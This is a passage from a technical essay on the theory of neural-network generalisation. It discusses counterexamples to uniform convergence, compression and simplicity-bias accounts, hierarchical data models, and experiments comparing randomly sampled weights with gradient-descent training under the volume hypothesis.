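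Each input has a signal part, which reveals its label (+1 or −1), and a noise part with D random components, where D is much larger than the number of training examples n. A linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on all the examples. In this set-up, the signal contributes 4 times the label to the output on any input. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, their contribution is random, with a typical size of 32 × √(n/D). With 1,000 examples and ten million noise components, that is about 0.3, which is small compared with the signal's contribution, so the model almost never misclassifies a new input.

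On a training example, the signal contributes 4 times the label. The noise weights include that example's own noise, which adds about 32 times the label, for a total of about 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal, changes the output to about 4 − 32 = −28 times the label, so the model gets every example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this reversed data set was as likely to occur as the original.

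A uniform guarantee must cover almost all likely data sets, and the ones it leaves out must be the same for every function. So it must allow for this model on its reversed data, where the training error is 100% and the true error is close to zero. This makes any two-sided uniform bound close to 1, even though every model in the shrunken class generalises almost perfectly.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of slightly different size. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, even with some 60,000 training points, although its test error kept falling as they added data. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points. These examples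 are artificial, and they note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

Defenders of Wilson's view can only partly answer this objection by pointing out that the newer bounds depend on the individual function rather than the size of a class. The Occam bound gives each function its own limit, but all the limits must hold on the same data. Hoeffding's inequality works equally well in both directions, so each limit must also hold, almost unchanged, when the training error is higher than the true error. The reversed data set then forces the limit for most of these linear models close to 1, which means that no code fixed in advance can describe most of them in fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that PAC-Bayes bounds fail here too.

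The better reply is that the newer bounds apply to a different network. If we set the noise weights to zero, the linear model has only a few weights left, keeps its low error and has a good bound. Compression may remove the irregularities from a deep network in a similar way. But as Nagarajan and Kolter point out, a bound on the simplified model does not fully explain why the original generalises. How much this matters depends on how similar the two models are. Rounding a language model's weights to a few bits raises its loss by only about 0.1 nats per token, so the bound describes a model much like the one people use. Wilson says that image networks trained along a limited number of directions also often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones. But the networks with the best bounds on ImageNet perform clearly worse, and Lotfi and colleagues leave open how the compressed and uncompressed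 networks are related.

### What a bound leaves unexplained

A bound can certify that a network generalises without explaining how training found it. A test set is better for certification alone. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the test error. The Occam bound is more informative because it shows that a short description is enough for a small gap, whatever the source of the data. But it assumes that training has found a function with both a short description and a low training error. The bound doesn't explain why training should find such a function, and learning theory doesn't guarantee that it will. Gradient descent could find one of the many functions with long descriptions that fit equally well, and some data have no short description.

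Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape. Wilson suggests that larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions because flat solutions take up more of weight space as networks grow, which is close to the volume hypothesis. But he calls the reason for this bias an open question.

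A model can also generalise without having a short description. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that compressible networks generalise, not the converse, and most of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear models generalise without being compressible.

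## The view that the explanation lies in the structure of the data

A preference for small norms, for functions that many weight settings produce, or for short descriptions helps a learner only if the true pattern has the preferred property. According to the fourth view, this match between preference and data explains generalisation, and no account of the learner alone can.

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment supports this view. Their networks had the same biases whether they were trained on true or random labels, but only the true labels suited those biases.

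*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to look at the data. A method that assumes only that similar inputs have similar labels needs a training example close to every new input. With P examples in d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as P^(−1/d). By one estimate, ImageNet photographs vary in about 50 independent ways, so halving the distance would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many photographs. Networks do well on ImageNet without that many, so the task must have far more structure than this assumption captures.

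### The gap in the appeal to simplicity

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the other explanations leave out this step and that the word "simplicity" hides the omission. They start from the fact that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions, not of its members. Suppose a learner must choose among a thousand functions, each a table that assigns a random label to every possible image. Each function is as complicated as a function can be. Yet with 50,000 examples, the finite-class bound limits the gap to about one percentage point, the same as for a thousand straight lines.

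The newer accounts instead concern individual functions. Their proponents identify a property that training favours, such as a low norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, interpret it as simplicity, and conclude that favouring it helps generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a long description in one code has a short one in another, and nothing in the learning problem determines which code is right.

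The norm has the same problem. In the linear model with two weights, the training example had the input (1, 2) and the label 5, and the smallest-norm solution was (1, 2). If we measure the second input in units twice as large, the example becomes (1, 1) and the smallest-norm solution becomes (2.5, 2.5), which is (2.5, 1.25) in the old units. The prediction for the new input (1, 0) changes from 1 to 2.5, although only the units have changed.

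Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. But this constant can be thousands of bits, while the functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled have only 128 bits of output.

Finally, Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation without an assumption about the problem. Bounds based on norms and margins use the norm to pick out a class of functions and then prove a guarantee for the whole class, not for individual functions. Compression bounds do apply to individual functions, but they are tight only if functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by appealing to the structure of real data sets.

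The Occam bound does not explain why simplicity should help generalisation, because it holds equally for a code that gives its shortest strings to the most erratic functions. The bound is tighter when the code, chosen before seeing the data, gives short strings to functions that turn out to fit them, so favouring simple functions helps only if simple functions fit the data.

Classical theory also relies on an assumption, namely that a small class of functions contains an accurate one. But even if that assumption is wrong, the theory guarantees a small gap between training and true error, a guarantee that interpolating networks lack.

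### Three ways to close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify the preference for simple functions, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of inductive reasoning that we should consider simpler candidates for the laws of nature more likely. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that we would then be inferring simplicity from the success we wanted it to explain.

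Another possibility is that people make data simple when they collect it. They decide what to measure, sort cases into classes and put the results in a standard form. These choices may leave patterns that a network can find, even when nobody adds them by hand and the network receives only the colour values of pixels. This seems plausible for a curated collection such as CIFAR-10, but much less so for text from the internet, which developers use largely as they find it.

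The third way, and the easiest of the three to test, is to make a separate assumption for each domain. For images, Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks are well suited to using the particular statistics of photographs, such as correlations among many pixels at once and power laws across scales. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such work a retreat because it gives up on a general principle.

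### How compressible real data are

Defenders of simplicity can best reply by accepting that they are making an assumption about the world and showing that it holds widely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings, almost all of which are incompressible. If real data sets are compressible and networks favour compressible patterns, the theorem has little bearing on practice.

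Goldblum and colleagues measured how compressible labels are by using trained classifiers as compressors. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, that label takes about −log₂ p bits to record. With a classifier whose average loss is 0.5 nats, the training labels of CIFAR-10 would take about 36,000 bits instead of 166,000, plus the size of the compressed classifier. If the compressed classifier took 80,000 bits, the total saving would be 50,000 bits, which would almost never be possible with random labels. The team achieved large savings with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with fully connected networks on most of the tabular data sets (which record each case as a row of values) that they tried.

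They also derived a no-free-lunch theorem from incompressibility. If n labels are drawn at random from C classes, then with high probability every classifier p has an average loss on them of at least about

ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p)),

where K(p) is its complexity in bits. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, a classifier of 10,000 bits cannot get its loss below about 2.16 nats, compared with 2.30 for guessing.

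The compression results prove that real labels are far from random, but they explain only a little about why networks generalise. Any small enough classifier that predicts well also compresses the labels, so saying that a network compresses them is partly another way of saying that it predicts them well. The results also do not identify which kind of structure matters.

A more informative experiment applied convolutional networks to data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, yet the networks predicted well, and compression bounds came close to their test errors. Some of what helps a convolutional network on photographs therefore also helps on data without spatial structure.

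Goldblum and colleagues then looked for the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from formulas made of addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to sequences fell exponentially as complexity increased. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions.

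GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text, so the team also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. The models generated binary strings of length ten, and the team measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. A constant string has complexity 1 and an alternating one has complexity 2. The random models were exponentially more likely to generate low-complexity strings than complex ones, and training on text made this preference stronger.

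This supports the claim that the architecture has a bias before training, though a tendency to repeat symbols is a very limited form of simplicity. The experimenters also chose the languages in which they measured complexity, so the results do not answer the objection about language. The results do show that, by some reasonable measures, networks are biased towards simplicity and many real data sets are simple, which may be all that defenders of simplicity need in practice.

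### Tasks built from hierarchical rules

Another approach is to build artificial data with a known structure and find out which parts of that structure a network needs. Cagnetta and colleagues did this with the Random Hierarchy Model, which imitates how a picture contains a face, a face contains eyes and a mouth, and an eye contains edges. Each class can produce any of m different groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can produce any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, the last of which is the input. Groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms. The team drew these rules at random, but allowed no group to stand for two features.

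Suppose there are 8 classes and three levels, with 8 features at each level, 8 synonyms for each feature, and two features in each group. An input then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Changing one symbol can change the class, and the class depends on all eight symbols, so neither smoothness nor a small number of relevant symbols makes the task easy.

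Deep networks learned such tasks from about n_c × m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Two-layer networks, tested on tasks with two levels, needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. The difference grows very quickly with the number of levels. With four levels, the formula for deep networks gives about 33,000 examples, out of about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs.

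The formula comes from a statistical clue in the data. The three-level example has 64 possible pairs of neighbouring symbols. Within one class, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices lead to the pair at a given position, so each pair results from eight of them on average. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, so some pairs are more common in one class than in another. Synonymous pairs have the same frequencies, so a learner can recognise synonyms by counting.

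The counts must be accurate enough to reveal these differences. Of P training examples, about P/512 belong to a given class and have a given pair at a given position. The relative sampling error is therefore about 1/√(P/512), or about 35% when P is 4,096 (8 × 512). Networks appear to use these differences, because at about the predicted number of examples, swapping one synonym for another stopped changing the second layer's output.

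Cagnetta and colleagues then changed the rules so that every group of symbols was equally common in every class. The task kept its hierarchy, and the network's layers still matched it, but deep convolutional networks remained close to guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when the team trained them in a way that kept them from learning new features. Besides a matching architecture, the networks therefore needed data with local clues about the class and training that turned those clues into features.

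This result is also evidence against the idea that low Kolmogorov complexity is what makes data learnable. The rules in the example with 17 million inputs take up only 1,152 bits, and the version without local clues takes no more to describe. The smallest case of that version is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd. A very short program can compute parity, but gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently.

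How well the model describes real images is less certain. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, which gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, a range they consider comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide, and they chose values that seemed reasonable rather than measuring them on photographs. Later research has extended the model to features with unequal frequencies and to the structure of language, and *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) examines what can be proved about learning it.

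### Where a preference for simplicity does harm

If simplicity helps only when it suits the data, it should hurt on some tasks. Shah and colleagues created such tasks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one data set, a single threshold on one input separated the two classes. Each of several other inputs also separated them, but only if the classifier divided that input's range into five intervals. A network could use any or all of these inputs.

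Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest feature. The team measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they randomised the simplest feature, the AUC fell to 0.5, although the other features still determined the class. When they randomised all the others instead, it stayed at 1. Adding more complicated features made no difference.

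Such a network looks perfect on ordinary test data but fails as soon as the simple feature stops being reliable. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of this extreme bias used partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. They rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group than another, even in balanced data, merely because that group is more complex for the model.

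Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, the search found functions almost identical to ReLU and its smooth relative GeLU. For several other tasks, it found activations that made complicated functions more likely, and these gave better results. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention tabular data as an example of such a task. Goldblum and colleagues' networks also predicted well on tabular data, but their bias may not have been the best one for it.

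Even within image classification, the best strength of the bias varies by task. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the strength in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images to text. In one version, they replaced ReLU with a function that equals ReLU when a parameter β is 1 and becomes smoother as β decreases. They measured simplicity by how strongly the output responds to coarse, low-frequency changes in an image compared with fine, high-frequency ones. They then trained the models further on each task.

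| β (CLIP with a ResNet-50) | Low- to high-frequency sensitivity | CIFAR-10, three test sets | Wildlife photographs (F1 score) | CIFAR-10 under attack | CIFAR-10 with corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.74% | 34.94% | 41.21% | 79.70% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.04% | 36.61% | 40.68% | 79.45% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.79% | 36.49% | 28.07% | 81.25% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.05% | not reported | 26.59% | 78.63% |

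(The CIFAR-10 average covers the original test set and two variants with a distribution shift. The score for wildlife photographs averages familiar and shifted data. The attack is PGD, which uses the network's gradients to find small changes to an image that cause mistakes.)

The smoothest setting in the table was the most accurate on new CIFAR-10 photographs and the least accurate under attack. The gains on ordinary images are small and the loss under attack is large, but part of that loss may come from stronger attacks. Attack images computed on the smoother versions of this model also lowered the accuracy of a different, unmodified network, from 55.3% to 53.5%, which suggests that smoothing makes the attacks somewhat more effective.

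The best strength of a simplicity bias can also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network behaves as if it were minimising the total length of a description of the training labels. This total is the number of bits needed to describe a model, which is fixed, plus the number needed to record the labels with the model's help, which grows with the number of examples. A simple feature takes few bits to describe, so it gives the shorter total when data are scarce. A complicated but more accurate feature saves some bits on every example, and it gives the shorter total once these savings exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

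The experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. The digit's shape always determined the right answer. Its colour, a much simpler feature, agreed with the label 75% of the time, so recording each label still takes about 0.81 bits when the colour is known. If describing a model of the shapes takes 2,000 more bits than describing a model of the colours, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 examples. Real networks did switch, though gradually. Across all versions of the experiment, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

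The agreement is impressive, but the measure of simplicity depends on the network. Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's fixed cost by training networks on that feature alone and summing their excess loss as they learned it. "Simple" therefore means "quick for this kind of network to learn", which fits Sterkenburg and colleagues' point that the choice of language is part of the bias. The experiments also used only small fully connected networks on small images.

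More data did not always make the networks more reliable. In another version of the experiment, Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit's shape, and added to each image a column of pixels with one of a hundred random patterns. The pattern indicated how colour and label were related in that image, so a network that memorised all hundred could predict every label. The networks relied mainly on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when trained on more. Relying on the patterns improved their predictions on similar images but would fail on images with new patterns.

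## Does generalisation need gradient descent? Tests with randomly sampled weights

A network's bias towards functions that generalise may come from gradient descent, or random weights may already be more likely to produce those functions. One way to find out is to draw weights at random until they fit the training data, then test the network on new examples. If it does as well as a trained network of the same architecture, gradient descent is just a fast way to find a fit. If it does much worse, training must be selecting better solutions from among those that fit.

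### The cost of guessing

Guess and Check, the procedure in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, draws random weights until the network fits the training data. Researchers repeat it until they have hundreds or thousands of fitting networks, then average the networks' test accuracy. The procedure never calculates a gradient, so any generalisation must come from the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the data.

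The drawback of Guess and Check is the number of guesses it needs. A network that chose between two classes by tossing a coin would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 examples by chance would take 10³⁰ attempts. Random networks don't behave exactly like coin tosses, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of examples. In practice, this limits Guess and Check to two classes and a few dozen images, so experiments on larger training sets need another method.

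### Gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used an approximation as their substitute. As the layers of a random network grow infinitely wide, the distribution of its functions approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel follows from the architecture. Standard formulas then give the Bayesian posterior over functions.

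In their main experiment, a fully connected network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images. The team identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training set. They trained the network a million times from different random starts, drew a million functions from the Gaussian process, and counted how often each function appeared.

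The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and their frequencies typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the two. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The team found similar agreement with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They concluded that most of the bias exists before training and that the optimiser only modifies it. These modifications can still matter in practice. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

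The agreement was much weaker when the team randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD then had an error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and only 24.3% of the SGD results were functions that both methods found. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noise reduces the differences in probability between functions until these differences no longer outweigh the other influences on SGD. Their conclusion therefore applies mainly to clean data.

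The comparison also has two weaknesses on clean data. A Gaussian process leaves out feature learning. In the main experiment it also had to produce outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images, while Guess and Check requires only the right sign. The stricter condition makes it unlikely that the decision boundary passes very close to a training example, so it may favour functions that generalise better than those that only get the signs right.

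### The volume hypothesis and the starting weights

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues ran the experiment with real networks and proposed the volume hypothesis. They argued that if good solutions fill most of the space, an optimiser is likely to reach one whatever its own bias. They compared randomly sampled networks with trained networks that had similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and reported similar test accuracy.

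Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. Large weights give large outputs, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero and training practically stops. The decision boundary may then lie very close to some examples. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, training continues and moves the boundary away from those examples.

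The overall scale of the weights makes no difference to Guess and Check. If we multiply all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by 10, every output grows tenfold, so the network still predicts the same class.

Peleg and Hein used 16 training images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and a small convolutional network called LeNet. They collected 2,000 networks that fit these images with each method. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

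They also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD evidently moves from typical fitting solutions to unusually good ones, contrary to the volume hypothesis. But most of the generalisation in this easy task did not need gradient descent, since random sampling with 16 training examples scored about 33 points above chance and SGD added 12.5 more.

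Adjusting the loss for weight size, which is necessary because larger weights can lower the loss by themselves, caused a separate problem. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' norms. This works for networks of the same shape but can mislead when their widths differ. For example, a layer that copies 100 inputs unchanged doesn't stretch them, but its weights have a norm of 10. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output that they found on the training and test images. Among sampled networks with similar adjusted losses, accuracy rose with width under the first method and fell under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

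By that measure, wider networks generalised better after SGD, while Guess and Check gave nearly the same accuracy at every width. The share of random settings that fitted the data was also about the same at every width. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Training on 400 images showed that even the narrowest networks had weights that generalised well, but SGD didn't find such weights when it had only a few dozen images.

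Extra layers always made Guess and Check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do well when there is enough data.

### Estimating volumes without guessing

Physicists use Wang–Landau sampling to measure rare sets of configurations without waiting to find them by chance. It estimates the density of states, which here means the number of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why checking every setting is impractical. A network with just 100 weights, each −1 or +1, has about 10³⁰ settings, and checking one every nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

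The method sorts settings into boxes by their training and test accuracy, and works as follows:

1. Give every box the same estimated size, and start from some setting of the weights.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and find the box that the new setting belongs to.
3. If that box has a smaller estimated size than the current one, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the current box's estimate divided by the new box's estimate.
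4. Multiply the estimate for the box where the walk now is by a factor f, initially about 2.7, and record the visit.
5. Once the walk has visited all the boxes about equally often, replace f by its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is almost 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time in the largest boxes. Here each visit to a box raises the estimate of its size and makes the walk less likely to return, which pushes the walk towards rare settings. If one box is a million times as large as another, 14 visits are enough to raise its estimate by a factor of more than a million. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true sizes. We can then see which test accuracy is most common among the boxes with perfect training accuracy.

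Mele and colleagues applied the method to training error only. An earlier study by Ge Zhang (2022), *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also measured test accuracy. The task was to separate two arms of a spiral, with 40 training points and networks of three or four hidden layers. At the same training loss, networks trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent, did worse on new points than typical weight settings, scoring between 71% and 78% compared with between 83% and 87%.

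Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, using larger training sets and a version of the method that moves through weight space with molecular dynamics. In many of their classification and regression models, typical weight settings with a low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD. They call this the "high-entropy advantage", where entropy is the logarithm of the volume in weight space. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

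### The effect of more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images in their main comparisons, and Yang and colleagues many more. To study the range between, Pakman and colleagues ran Wang–Landau sampling on networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. The networks had about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1. The longest run took 645 hours.

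The table gives the test accuracy of the base network. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image. Other accuracies were so much rarer that a randomly sampled setting that fits every training image would almost certainly score close to this figure.

| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
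|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, SGD's lead over random sampling fell from 27 points at 30 images to 7 points at 600. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 25 points to 8 over the same range, though it was slightly smaller at 300 images than at 600. The team tested three networks on each data set, and in three of these six cases SGD's lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images SGD was still ahead in every case, by 7 to 12 points.

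Full-batch gradient descent had a larger lead over random sampling than SGD did in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Any advantage gradient descent has here therefore doesn't come from the noise of random batches, which agrees with Geiping and colleagues' results.

How far random sampling is catching up also depends on whether we compare the gap in accuracy or the ratio of mistakes. On MNIST, full-batch training's lead in accuracy fell from 30 points to 13.5, but both methods were becoming more accurate, which leaves less room for a large lead. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure it fell further behind. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The data therefore support the claim that the lead in accuracy is shrinking, but not yet that it will disappear.

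The networks also differ from ordinary ones because every weight is either −1 or +1. Gradient descent cannot adjust such weights directly, so the team trained real-valued weights and used only their signs in the network. This may have limited the trained networks' performance. The narrow-teacher theorem does not cover these networks, because it relies on switching off unused units, which requires weights of zero. Pakman and colleagues stress that their aim was to isolate an effect, not to model large-scale training.

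Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. In Ge Zhang's experiment, random sampling beat gradient descent with only 40 training points, although 40 points cover a two-dimensional spiral far better than 40 images cover the possible digits. The studies also used different criteria for a fit. Those most favourable to random sampling required a low training loss, or outputs close to their targets, whereas Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, required only correct answers. A low loss tends to keep the boundary away from the training examples, and gradient descent does the same after fitting them. Some of the apparent advantage of gradient descent may therefore come from low loss, but probably not all of it, because when Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, it still beat sampled networks with a similar adjusted loss.

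### Conflicting results on width and depth

Changes in the size of neural networks do not affect random sampling in a consistent way, although we might expect them to if the volume hypothesis held for neural networks in general.

Alexander and colleagues proved in 2025 that in matrix factorisation, the table-completion task, Guess and Check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied. Width seems to hurt because each entry in the product of two random matrices is a sum with one term for every hidden unit. By the central limit theorem, the entries become almost independent when there are very many units, so the known entries give almost no information about the missing ones. When many random matrices are multiplied, one pattern dominates the product and brings it close to rank 1, which helps if the true table has low rank. Gradient descent from small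 initial weights can still recover such tables with wide matrices, so wide networks need it in this setting.

| Study | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images in two classes | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, up to 600 images in ten classes | Better in five of six cases | Mixed |
| Ge Zhang, 40 points on a spiral | Worse | Better |
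| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation (proof) | Worse | Better |

Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Peleg and Hein's to the particular networks and data sets, and consider these differences unimportant for the volume hypothesis. But practitioners usually improve networks by making them larger. If random sampling gains nothing from width in some settings and loses accuracy in others, the volume hypothesis can't by itself explain why wider trained networks do better.

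### The chance of drawing a trained network

For networks of practical size, researchers can't yet measure how all the fitting solutions are distributed, but they can estimate the volume of weight space around a single solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights, move in random directions until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, and estimate the volume from the distances. Nearly all the volume comes from a few rare directions in which the weights can move very far before the predictions change that much, so plain random sampling greatly underestimates the volume. They reduce the error by using information that the Adam optimiser already records to sample more often from directions in which the predictions change slowly.

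For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random starting weights land in the region around the trained weights where the model behaves similarly is about one in 10^360,000,000. The probability of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one may be much higher, because the estimate covers only that region. For example, reordering the hidden units gives an identical model elsewhere in weight space. The estimate also isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis, which compares how much of weight space is taken up by good solutions and by bad ones that fit the training data equally well.

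Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, one of them with an extra loss term that rewarded bad answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted the training data but generalised worse. At the end of training it had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts, but earlier it had the larger one. The result concerns only one pair of networks, and we could not infer from even a large difference in volume per solution whether good solutions outnumber bad ones in total.

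They also doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Within a valley of the loss, gradient descent shrinks the error in steep directions exponentially faster than in shallow ones, so the final weights aren't distributed like the posterior. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given valley is roughly proportional to the valley's volume.

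### Does volume explain anything?

Pakman and colleagues object that the volume hypothesis, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a weight setting generalises depends on the new examples as well as the weights. If we kept the training set and changed the correct labels of all the test images, every region of weight space would keep its volume, but different regions would generalise. They consider simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, more basic. On this view, good solutions have a large volume because the true function is simple.

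This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as an explanation. Saying that most networks that fit the training data generalise explains little unless we add why the architecture favours certain functions and why those functions suit the data. But the hypothesis can be false, so it isn't a tautology. It failed for Peleg and Hein's networks with 16 images, where typical fits were clearly worse than trained ones. It also claims that gradient descent reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, which simplicity bias in random networks does not imply. An optimiser could consistently end at rare solutions even if random weights nearly always gave simple functions.

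### A larger experiment

A decisive test would sample typical solutions for ordinary networks on a full data set. CIFAR-10 would be a good choice because Das and colleagues' networks had test accuracies from 58.6% to 94.2% on it, depending on the training procedure. If typical solutions for the same architecture scored close to 94%, good training would only need to preserve an existing bias. If they scored close to 60%, most of the difference would come from the optimiser.

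Guessing weights is impossible at this scale, so the sampler would have to use gradients to move through weight space while still visiting regions in proportion to their volume. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each step of SGD, does this in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose note that it would take unrealistically long to explore the whole space. One could check the sampler by starting some runs from well-trained networks and others from poisoned ones, and seeing whether they settle at the same test accuracy. Sampled and trained networks should also have the same training loss and similar limits on their weights, so that a difference in test accuracy doesn't simply reflect a closer fit. Repeating the comparison with more data and wider networks would show whether the gap closes, as the volume hypothesis predicts, or persists because gradient descent has a bias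 of its own.

Gradient descent and random sampling could reach the same average accuracy and still choose different functions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose measuring how often training from a random starting point leads to a particular behaviour. Comparing that frequency with the volume of weight settings that produce the behaviour would directly test whether training selects solutions by volume.

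## How much structure must be built in? The case of convolution

The sampled and trained networks in those experiments had the same architecture, so comparing them cannot show how much the architecture contributes. It seems to contribute a lot for images, since Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks generalised far better than their fully connected ones of similar size. Researchers disagree about whether a network must be designed for images to generalise this well, or can learn the same structure with enough data and computation.

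### Local connections and shared weights

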